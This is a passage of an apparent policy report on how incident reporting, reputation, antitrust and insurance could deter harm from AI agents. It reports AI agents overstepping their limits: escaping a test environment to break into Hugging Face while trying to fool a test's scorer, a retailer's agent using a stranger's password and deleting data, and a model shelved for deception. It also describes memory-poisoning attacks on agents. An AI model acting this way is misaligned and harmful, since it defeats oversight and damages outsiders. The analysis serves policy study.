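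The two federal payments totalled $2m, which was trivial compared with losing the permits. Cruise's experience should make other companies afraid to file misleading reports, but it is weaker evidence that reporting makes them drive more safely, because the state objected to both the crash and Cruise's account of it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted it and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators.

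The reporting duty worked in Cruise's case because officials could compare what the company told them with a video. Outsiders normally have no such record of an AI developer's internal tests. Crash data also has a bias that AI reports would share. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars automatically send back data will learn of more crashes, and so report more, than one that waits for drivers to complain. Ranking companies by the number of reports would therefore penalise the ones that monitor most closely.

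Aviation has the ASRS, but airlines must also report accidents to federal investigators. AI law could make the same division. Developers could report near misses inside their own systems to a confidential body with no power to punish, but they would have to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computers promptly to the government and the victim. They would then have less to fear from discovering a fault early and a stronger reason to fix it before it affects outsiders.

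### What should a report contain?

Under SB 53, a developer need only give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a short and plain statement, and say whether it involved internal use of the model. A report on the Hugging Face break-in with only these details would give an official less information than OpenAI's public announcement.

Pustozerova and colleagues asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report should contain after someone attacks or compromises an AI agent. They start from the premise that an agent's failure usually develops over many steps, whereas a chatbot's mistake may come from a single question and answer. For example, an agent may read a poisoned web page on Monday, store an instruction from it in memory, and act on that instruction on Friday, so a report that described only Friday's action would miss the cause.

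They therefore want a record of the whole path to the incident, including the agent's messages and tool use, what it read from and wrote to memory, and which systems it could reach. The record would also describe how much autonomy the agent had in practice and how much it could have had. Where several agents worked together, it would show how they communicated and which had delegated tasks to others, information that would have been essential for understanding 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board.

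The paper is mainly about attacks on agents, but it suggests that the same description could help when an agent causes the harm, as in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Investigators would also need to know about the company's decisions. Arnold and Llerena ask how well OpenAI had sealed the test environment, when it detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The answers would help determine whether the company had been negligent, so companies have good reason to prefer a short, plain statement.

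The experts warn that more detailed reports could leak private data and attract attackers to the reporting system, since a database of agents' weaknesses would be valuable to criminals. They also did not agree on what reports are for. An engineer who wants to reproduce a failure needs the agent's exact software and settings, while a court needs evidence that nobody has altered the logs.

A company can't report details of an incident that it did not record at the time. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems and generally makes companies keep them for at least six months, but it does not specify that the logs must show tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attack that builds up slowly could go unnoticed until the early logs have been deleted.

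## Does bad publicity make companies deploy agents more carefully?

Official incident reports are mostly confidential, so customers, investors and staff usually learn about an incident from the news. Their reactions can cost a company money even if nobody sues it. In the deterrence condition, these costs are part of R, the company's own losses.

National Law Review reports that 38% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclose damage to their reputation as a risk of AI, more than disclose any other AI risk. But listing a risk takes almost no effort, so better evidence comes from how much money companies lose after an incident and what they do next.

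### How a bad reputation costs money

| Who reacts | How the company loses | What the reaction needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | They cancel or pay less | A rival product that looks safer |
| Investors | They pay less for shares, so raising money costs more | A reason to expect lower profits |
| Staff | They leave or turn down job offers | A similar job elsewhere |
| Business partners | They end contracts or demand stricter terms | Another supplier, or enough bargaining power |
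| Politicians | They pass stricter laws or withdraw support | Voters who care about the incident |

All these people must also hear about the incident and know who caused it. The posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki did not harm OpenAI's reputation until researchers worked out where they came from.

AI developers may have the most to lose from upsetting their staff, because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily find work with a rival. Fortune reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, hoping the rivals will tire of hearing it. OpenAI also seems to care what its staff think. When the three safety employees it had dismissed published a letter in October, it responded with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini reports. But the dispute was about why they had been dismissed,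 so winning it would not have made any test safer.

### Separating reputation from fines

Economists usually measure lost reputation with an event study, which compares a company's share price after bad news with what the price would probably have done otherwise. They first estimate how closely the shares normally follow the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

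where a and b come from the shares' behaviour before the news. Suppose a company is worth $20bn and its shares normally move exactly with the market, so that a is 0 and b is 1. On the day of an incident the market rises 1% and the shares fall 2%. The abnormal return is −3%, a loss of $600m.

Part of that loss is money that investors expect the company to pay out. If they expect $150m of fines and compensation and $50m of repairs, the remaining $400m is the estimate of lost reputation, meaning the future profit the company will lose as customers and others become less willing to deal with it. Repairs and lost reputation belong to R, while fines and compensation belong to q × D, the payments a company expects to be forced to make.

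Because the reputational loss is whatever remains, any mistake in the other figures changes it. If investors actually expected $300m of fines and compensation, the lost reputation would be only $250m. The remainder may also include money that investors expect the company to spend on better safeguards, which isn't a loss of reputation. News about one company can also move its rivals' shares. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) gives an example in which bad news at the chipmaker Intel lifts the shares of its rival AMD. A researcher who compared Intel with an index that included AMD could exaggerate Intel's loss.

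Nobody can run an event study of how OpenAI's share price reacted to the Hugging Face break-in, because its shares were not listed. Its private valuation is a poor substitute. *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced its target valuation to $1.25tn by early December. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap" (a down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one). The break-in may have contributed, but investors may also have become less enthusiastic about AI companies in general. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5tn, well below an earlier expectation of $2tn.

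### What happened in other industries

Jarrell and Peltzman (1985) studied drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the faulty products. Competitors' shares fell as well. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls, corrected problems in the data and found little evidence of a significant loss. The evidence for a large reputational penalty after recalls is therefore weaker than the original study suggested.

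The evidence is much stronger for accounting fraud. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had pursued for misstating their finances. Of every $100 of value that the companies lost, about $67 was lost reputation and $9 was legal penalties. The remaining $24 was the amount by which the false accounts had inflated the share price.

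The findings for pollution were very different. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that polluters' shares fell by about as much as the legal penalties would cost them, leaving little or no loss to attribute to reputation. A summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova gives the sample as 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them, so the comparison with fines rests on fewer than a third of the cases. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study, extended it to more recent years, and again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

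The most likely explanation is that the victims differ. Fraud deceives investors, who will charge the company more the next time it raises money. Pollution mostly harms neighbours, who may not be customers and so have no business to withdraw. Similarly, an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers harms someone who has no business to withdraw from the company that deployed it.

Studies of data breaches don't show a clear loss of reputation, although this explanation would predict one because breaches often expose a company's own customers. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, by Marechal, Celeny and colleagues, examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no statistically significant fall in share prices across the market. The analysis corrected for the larger price swings around an incident and for the market shocks shared by companies that had incidents at about the same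 time. Ostertág (2025) did find a measurable effect, but in only 48 incidents that companies had reported to the SEC. Customers may have become so used to breaches that they no longer see one company as worse than the rest.

Studies of corporate misconduct in general disagree about how investors react to it. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents and found losses of up to $89.78m. Investors reacted more strongly when influential media carried the story, especially if the incident was severe. Chen, Doukas and Zhang (2025), in *Are CSR incidents truly bad news?*, found no robust evidence that incidents affect share prices, and suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken other influences for the effect of the incidents. If influential coverage does increase losses, companies whose agents do the same damage could lose very different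 amounts depending on which media report it.

### Share prices after AI incidents

The few event studies of AI incidents mostly find losses. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell, especially for small companies and recent failures. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This ranking suggests that investors care most about whether the product works for paying customers.

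*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* reports a much larger average loss of 21.04% at five American companies. With so few companies, one collapse could account for most of that average. The study also found a 0.13% fall over three days across the financial industry.

Companies often don't disclose the risk of harm to outsiders to their investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the companies' filings with the SEC, which must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Only about 1% of the incidents led a company to revise its filing to mention what had happened.

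An agent's break-in would count as a system failure, so a listed company would probably mention that type of risk, but it might not mention the victims. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 disclosed incidents involving the safety, failures or limitations of AI systems, and in 245 of them the company named only itself as harmed. They also cite Jiang and others, who found that share prices react less to an incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. So a vague warning may protect a company from some of the reputational damage.

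Share prices show how large a penalty is, but not whether it makes anyone more careful. The same paper gives two more direct examples. Injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published them. In both cases, outsiders could compare companies using consistently measured figures. No such figures exist for how often each developer's agents escape a test.

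A reputational cost can also matter to a company even if it is too small for an event study to detect. A fall of 0.1% in a valuation of $1.25tn is $1.25bn, about 14 times the $88m calculated above as the largest penalty in California's case against OpenAI. Shares often move by more than 0.1% anyway, so researchers couldn't detect this fall after a single incident. Yet monitoring that cut the chance of the incident by 10 percentage points would save shareholders $125m on average. The weak results in other industries therefore don't prove that executives can ignore publicity, though executives are unlikely to act on a loss that nobody can detect.

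### Can reputation replace liability?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits may add little for products that sell in large numbers if unsafe products drive customers away. The market share of Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from taking contaminated capsules. Safety can also attract customers, and Volvo can charge more for its cars because of its safety record. Liability is worth having only for the safety it adds to what markets and regulators already achieve, and it is expensive. For every dollar that victims of product accidents receive through the courts, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

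One of their examples also shows that bad publicity can hurt a company unfairly. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, but a government study later attributed the problem to driver error. A court would at least have examined the evidence before ordering Audi to pay damages.

Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers react weakly to harm that is small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. Several of these conditions apply to AI agents, whose mistakes may be visible only in a log that the developer holds. The argument also applies better to large companies like OpenAI, because journalists and regulators watch products that millions of people use. They don't give that attention to a small firm that sells a bookkeeping agent to a few hundred shops.

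Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence came nowhere near justifying ending product liability, even if its only purposes were to deter harm and compensate victims. They added that it also exists to let injured people hold a manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell objected that the reply had exaggerated their claim. They had written in their original article that they were not calling for an immediate change to the law, and that liability is more useful where markets and regulation are weak.

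The best reason to keep liability for AI agents may be that reputation partly depends on it. Without California's investigation, customers would have known about only around a third of the occasions when, by the state's count, OpenAI lost control of its agents. Publicity can also help lawsuits. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, predicted that the New York Times story about the employees' ignored warnings would be "Exhibit One" if anybody sued the company.

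Polinsky and Shavell do not apply their argument to companies that harm strangers. They point out that a pizza parlour will lose business if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2bn in the quarter of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6bn in the next. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers.

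AI agents may be a partial exception. Customers can't judge a pizza by how recklessly the delivery van is driven, but a model that breaks into a stranger's server might do the same to a customer's. A bank that read about the Hugging Face incident had some reason to wonder what OpenAI's agents would do inside its own network. Such an incident is weak evidence about what customers should expect if the developer had removed the usual safeguards for a test, as OpenAI had. It is much stronger evidence if an ordinary product causes the harm, so reputation should protect strangers better from released agents than from internal tests.

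### Two delays in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported problems with deception and with keeping to authorised tasks.

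Fear of bad publicity is a plausible reason for the delay. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and a second break-in so soon after the first would have suggested that it had learned nothing. But OpenAI also had a legal reason, because California was already investigating and another incident would have helped any case against it. Ordinary quality control was another reason, since customers are usually the first to suffer when an agent exceeds its instructions. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

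The decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a delay to avoid releasing a faulty product, but weak evidence that it will do so to protect people who don't use the product. A clearer test would be whether it delayed a model that customers liked and that endangered only non-users.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

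A company can protect a good reputation before anything goes wrong, so reputation may have influenced the decision even if, as Amodei's account implies, no scandal prompted it. Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and restraint may help it win cautious customers and recruit staff who worry about safety. The timing also mattered to investors, because Anthropic had completed its share listing by 4 December, and they might have welcomed a lower risk of disaster or disliked the lost time. Amodei may equally have meant what he said, that the work on security and alignment needed six more weeks.

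How much Anthropic gives up is a better guide to how careful it is than its stated motive, because a careless company can copy a gesture that requires little sacrifice. Smaller-scale research continues during the training delay, which limits the sacrifice. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Holding back finished models looks more expensive, since Anthropic gives up sales that its rivals can take. It also delays deployment, whereas the training delay affects agents that do not exist yet.

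### When several laboratories have incidents

A company that delays deployment alone may lose customers to rivals, who also get some of the benefit of its caution because the public often blames a whole industry for what one company did. SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face* asks what lessons heads of corporate security should draw from the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents together.

The political reaction to the Hugging Face break-in also took up the time and political goodwill of companies that had not caused it. The attack came from OpenAI's own closed models, but companies that favour open-weight models feared that the government would respond by restricting those. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many companies, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter against a ban within days. Dozens then formed an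 alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence.

A shared reputation weakens each company's incentive to take care. Suppose an incident at any of four developers costs each of them $100m, because customers and politicians blame them all. One developer can spend $8m on a safeguard that cuts its own chance of an incident by five percentage points. The safeguard would save that developer only an expected $5m, so it doesn't buy it, even though the expected saving across all four is $20m. If all four bought the safeguard, each would spend $8m and save an expected $20m.

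Rivalry can also encourage caution. If customers blame only the laboratory that had the incident, they can switch to a safer one, which then has a reason to stay safer. This incentive weakens as more laboratories report incidents. OpenAI's spokesman has already said that every major laboratory has identified the same problem, and a customer who believes this has little reason to switch. But more reports may also make politicians more willing to regulate the whole industry.

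Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing to take the same precautions. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois safety laws, asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. Independent bodies would check that every company complies.

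### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers argue that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

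American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. The subscribers must show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Public statements that slowing down would be wise seem like weak evidence of an agreement, particularly when the companies have kept releasing models.

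A real pact between developers to postpone their models would be riskier. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. A court could reject the developers' safety argument for the same reason, although they could try to distinguish a shared testing standard from an agreement to sell less. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can also recover three times their losses. A developer's lawyers might therefore consider a safety agreement with rivals riskier than deploying a model carelessly on their own.

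Before the suit, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell developers that they may warn one another about a flaw that lets agents escape a test, which hardly restricts competition. They could also say whether developers may agree on how long to hold back a model while they fix the flaw.

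## How do insurers affect the way companies deploy agents?

An insurer can charge a company for carelessness before an incident, whereas bad publicity costs it money afterward. The company pays a yearly premium, and in return the insurer covers certain losses, such as damages the company owes to other people. Whether this makes the company more careful depends mainly on how its precautions affect the premium.

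An uninsured company that is certain to have to pay for any harm would buy the $2m safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500m harm from 2% to 1%, because the safeguard saves it an expected $5m. If an insurer covers the whole harm for $10m a year regardless of what the company does, the safeguard saves the company nothing and the company doesn't buy it, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer charges $10m without the safeguard and $5m with it, the safeguard again saves the company $5m and is worth its $2m cost.

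An insurer's premium covers the claims it expects to pay, plus its own costs and profit. If the company had only a 30% chance of having to pay for the harm, expected claims would be $3m without the safeguard and $1.5m with it. A $1.5m discount would not justify spending $2m on the safeguard. Insurance therefore mostly passes on the incentive that liability creates, and where liability is weak, the discount will be small.

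Insurance can correct a company's estimate of its risk if the insurer understands that risk better than the company does. The company that wrongly put its risk at 0.2% might discover its mistake from the insurer's quote. A victim's insurance can help too, because an insurer that has paid a victim can usually take over the claim and sue whoever caused the loss. If the dental clinic had cyber insurance, its insurer could pay the $300,000 and then sue the retailer, with more money and experience than the clinic has. That would raise q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay.

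Besides setting the premium, insurers can make a company pay the first part of any loss (the deductible). They can also inspect its systems, refuse a claim if it has let a promised safeguard lapse, or refuse to insure it at all. Trout and colleagues report that good safeguards can lower premiums by up to about 40% for nuclear plants and up to 25% in cyber insurance.

### What an insurer has to see

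These tools work only if the insurer can tell a careful company from a careless one. It needs to know which safeguards are running, how much the company uses its agents and what they can access. It also needs evidence that the safeguards prevent claims. An annual questionnaire is not enough, because a company can switch off its monitoring or connect an agent to its payment system the day after the policy starts. OpenAI ran its July test without protections that its public products have, so an insurer that inspected only those products would have misjudged the risk.

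An insurer that can't tell which companies have a safeguard has to charge them all the same premium. Suppose half its customers have the safeguard and expected claims of $5m each, while the other half have expected claims of $10m each. A premium of $7.5m covers the average expected claims but overcharges each careful company by $2.5m. Some careful companies will drop their insurance, and the premium will then rise towards $10m, a process economists call adverse selection.

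Insurers may not yet know much about how well their customers manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of underwriters, who decide whom to insure and on what terms, at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Nearly half thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run businesses, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

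### Silent cover

Most insurance for agents comes from general policies that insurers wrote without agents in mind. If a policy neither names nor excludes AI, the insurer may have to pay when an agent causes a kind of loss the policy covers. Trout and colleagues put this silent cover at more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents in March 2026. They argue for a new market in AI insurance, and Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such a market.

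Silent cover, where a policy covers losses caused by agents without mentioning them, creates moral hazard because the premium doesn't rise with the risk. If an insurer never asks about agents, a retailer can give one the power to delete files and still pay the same premium.

| Policy | Agent losses it may cover | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Break-ins, leaked data, restoring systems, lost income | Insurers mostly clarifying the wording |
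| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' losses from faulty software or services | Some exclusions, some express cover |
| General liability | Injury, damage to physical property, defamation | Optional standard exclusions since January |
| Directors and officers | Claims that managers misled investors or supervised badly | Very broad exclusions at some insurers |

Sources disagree about whether cyber insurers are excluding AI risks. Jeziorski's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) says insurers are rapidly adding sweeping exclusions to cyber and other policies. But Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which drew on interviews with executives and analysts, found that cyber insurers were mostly explaining how existing wording applied to AI. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* likewise calls cyber policies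 the most stable source of cover for now. Claims Journal's account seems better supported, though the executives have an interest in making their product sound dependable.

Even without an exclusion, a cyber policy may not cover what an agent does. Most such policies are designed for security events, such as a break-in or a theft of data by an employee. There is no break-in when an agent deletes a database using access its owner gave it. Claims Journal reports that some insurers may not treat a costly decision as a cyber event if the agent was working as designed. The retailer's agent did break in, using a stranger's password, but it was the policyholder's own software, and a policy written for outside hackers may not address that case.

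### The new exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 it introduced three optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) lists them with Verisk's descriptions.

| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
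|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code. This definition seems to cover any agent built on a language model. Trout and colleagues object that it treats software that only writes text the same as agents that act, although their risks are very different.

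The Verisk forms may change little for many agent losses. General liability policies usually don't count electronic data as tangible property, so the retailer probably could not have claimed for the clinic's deleted records anyway. The exclusions matter more when an agent defames a stranger or controls a machine that injures somebody.

Insurers in all 50 states have won approval to exclude AI from standard liability policies (LaPorte, 2026, *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*). Approval only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and nobody knows how many policies now contain one. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will hold back because customers may prefer a rival's policy. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co says that the 2026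 renewals will give the first real sign of how far insurers intend to go. By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability and professional policies.

Some insurers have written much broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies covering directors, professional errors and the management of pension funds, applies to any claim arising from the use or development of AI, including a company's failure to notice that someone else's material was AI-generated. The exclusion's definition of AI, quoted in Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions or recommendations. Read literally, that includes an email spam filter. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion,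 which removes coverage for any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI.

Courts may apply these phrases less broadly than the wording suggests. Jones Day points out that courts traditionally interpret exclusions narrowly and expect clear language. Its lawyers, like Dubose and Van Houten, advise policyholders. Policyholders can also try to negotiate the wording before they sign.

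### Policies that expressly cover AI

A few companies sell affirmative cover, which explicitly insures against AI losses. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, the insurer AXA XL and the reinsurer Munich Re (aiSure). Their policies cover risks such as models performing worse than promised, false output and intellectual property infringement. Some are separate policies, and others add AI cover to an existing policy, often with a lower limit.

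Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50m for the separate policies, and describe them as expensive, scarce and often narrow. A $50m limit would cover the clinic's claim many times over, but only a tenth of the $500m harm in the example above. Fenwick says that such policies are not yet widely adopted. Large companies can also set up a captive, an insurer they own, to cover what other insurers exclude. A captive creates little moral hazard because the group still bears the losses.

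Other firms want to combine insurance with supervision. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10m and plans to monitor every agent a customer runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money. An insurer that sees each action as it happens would have most of the information that a questionnaire misses. To cover large losses, Harbor would need far more than $10m or backing from other insurers.

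### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers normally set premiums from past claims. Agents have produced few claims, and those soon become a poor guide to future losses because agents' abilities change quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. An annual policy could therefore start with an agent that handles two-hour tasks and end with one that handles sixteen-hour tasks. The risk also depends on how a company uses the model, since one that may be harmless when summarising documents can cause ruinous losses when trading shares.

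Insurers may also face many losses at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of a claim for one faulty item. Whole industries face the same danger when their businesses all rely on one of three model providers.

In the earlier example, 1,000 businesses each have a 2% chance of losing $500,000 of data in a year. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $10m a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will usually fall within about $2m of that, because bad luck at some businesses is offset by good luck at others. If every loss comes from a single defect in a shared model, the average is still $10m a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $500m in the other.

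Selling more policies doesn't solve this. In a model by Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, the variance of the average claim approaches

s(1 − s) × (C − N)²

as the number of policies grows. Here s is the chance of a shared failure, C is the average claim per policy in a year with one, and N is the average in a normal year. In the example s is 2%, C is $500,000 and N is zero, so the standard deviation is $70,000 per policy, seven times the average claim of $10,000. The insurer must hold a lot of money in reserve, and customers pay for that through their premiums.

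Insurers respond by setting low limits and excluding losses that start with a failure of the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend these exclusions for now. A deployer could then be covered for its own configuration mistakes but not for the model's mistakes, and only detailed logs could show which had caused the loss. Limits per event also create disputes over whether thousands of failures from one defect count as one event. After the attack on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars in insurance depended on whether it counted as one event or two.

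### Pricing on tests instead of claims

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers should test an agent before insuring it rather than wait for claims to accumulate. Performance tests estimate how often the agent fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, shows how bad a failure could be. To set the premium, the insurer would multiply the chance of failure by its likely cost and by how much the company uses the agent. It would then adjust for the agent's safeguards, the industry and the risk that many agents fail at once, and add its profit.

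Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in one of every 100,000 test tasks, each deletion costs $50,000, and the company runs 200,000 tasks a year. Expected claims are $100,000 a year. If an approval step halves the failure rate in tests, expected claims fall to $50,000, and the insurer can offer a discount immediately instead of waiting years for claims to fall. The tests are also run on the company's current agent, whereas claims data come from older agents at other companies.

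Nuclear insurance offers some evidence that insurers can estimate rare risks. In the 1970s, with hardly any accidents to study, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found this roughly right, whereas a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years. But the insurers were inspecting reactors, which changed more slowly than AI agents do.

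If a premium depends on a test score, developers have a reason to train agents to do well on the test, whether or not this makes the agents safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for a way to fool a test's scorer. Very rare disasters are also hard to find by testing. Trout's employer maintains AIUC-1, a standard that requires agents to pass tests every quarter, so it would gain if insurers adopted this approach. The report discloses that connection. Its many co-authors include staff of insurers, AI developers and universities, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

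### Pricing on what the agent did

Xu and colleagues propose pricing an "episode", which combines a customer, a task and the agent's trace (the record of the tools it used and the messages it sent). They include the customer because the same action can be harmless for one customer and ruinous for another.

The method first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing or deleting. It then scores the action on how far its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly the agent caused it. This score is multiplied by how irreversible the action is, so an agent that only reads files creates no insurable risk. Fixed rules then turn the scores and the customer's circumstances into an expected claim. No language model judges the result, so a customer or an insurer can check every step.

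For example, suppose a planned deletion has a 2% chance of destroying $500,000 of data, and the method attributes 80% of the loss to the agent. If the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit, the expected claim is 2% × 80% × $250,000, or $4,000. The system would pause the agent for a human check if the check would reduce expected claims by more than it costs.

Xu and colleagues tested trace-based pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes. A flat price for every user of a product differed from the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while a price based on traces differed by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial businesses underpaid by up to $55,000. Low-risk customers in the simulation then left and the flat price rose, a pattern known as adverse selection.

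In another test of the method, on 1,000 real traces from coding agents, better pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses. When the traces triggered checks on risky actions, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. People had to review 18.8% of episodes. Letting a panel of AI models choose what to review gave about the same protection, but people had to review 51.3% of episodes.

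The fall in pricing error is limited evidence of accuracy, because the prices were tested against losses generated by the paper's own rules. Experts accepted 295 of 300 of the method's labels, but the dollar figures came from public incidents, not insurers' claims. On real coding tasks, the risk score predicted failure only moderately well, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper presents its results as evidence about which policies work better, not as usable prices. It also limits the method to agents with defined jobs and restricted permissions, which excludes the general-purpose agents that could behave least predictably.

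The result about checks is more useful for deterrence. But if the decision to run a check depends on expected claims, the check protects outsiders only to the extent that they can claim. In the example, the expected harm is $10,000, so a $6,000 check would be worthwhile for society, but the system would skip it because the insurer expects to save only $4,000.

### Electricity, anaesthesia and cyber attacks

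Insurers have helped make other technologies safer. In 1894, American property insurers who were worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories to test equipment and set standards. Its mark became an informal condition for getting insurance, and public codes later adopted some of its standards. In 1996, Underwriters Laboratories published a standard for a device that cuts the power when a damaged wire sparks, and three years later the national electrical code required the device. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements must have contributed.

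Anaesthetists used insurers' records in a similar way. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, their professional society and insurers began pooling confidential files on past claims to find out what had gone wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many people credit the project with much of that fall, though equipment also improved.

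Fire insurers and the malpractice insurers that covered anaesthesia paid for much of the harm, so preventing it saved them money. A fire insurer pays when the building burns, and an injured patient knows which hospital to sue. But many strangers harmed by agents will never claim, so an insurer has less to gain by protecting them. Claims also take years to settle, which mattered less for anaesthesia than it would for agents that change every few months.

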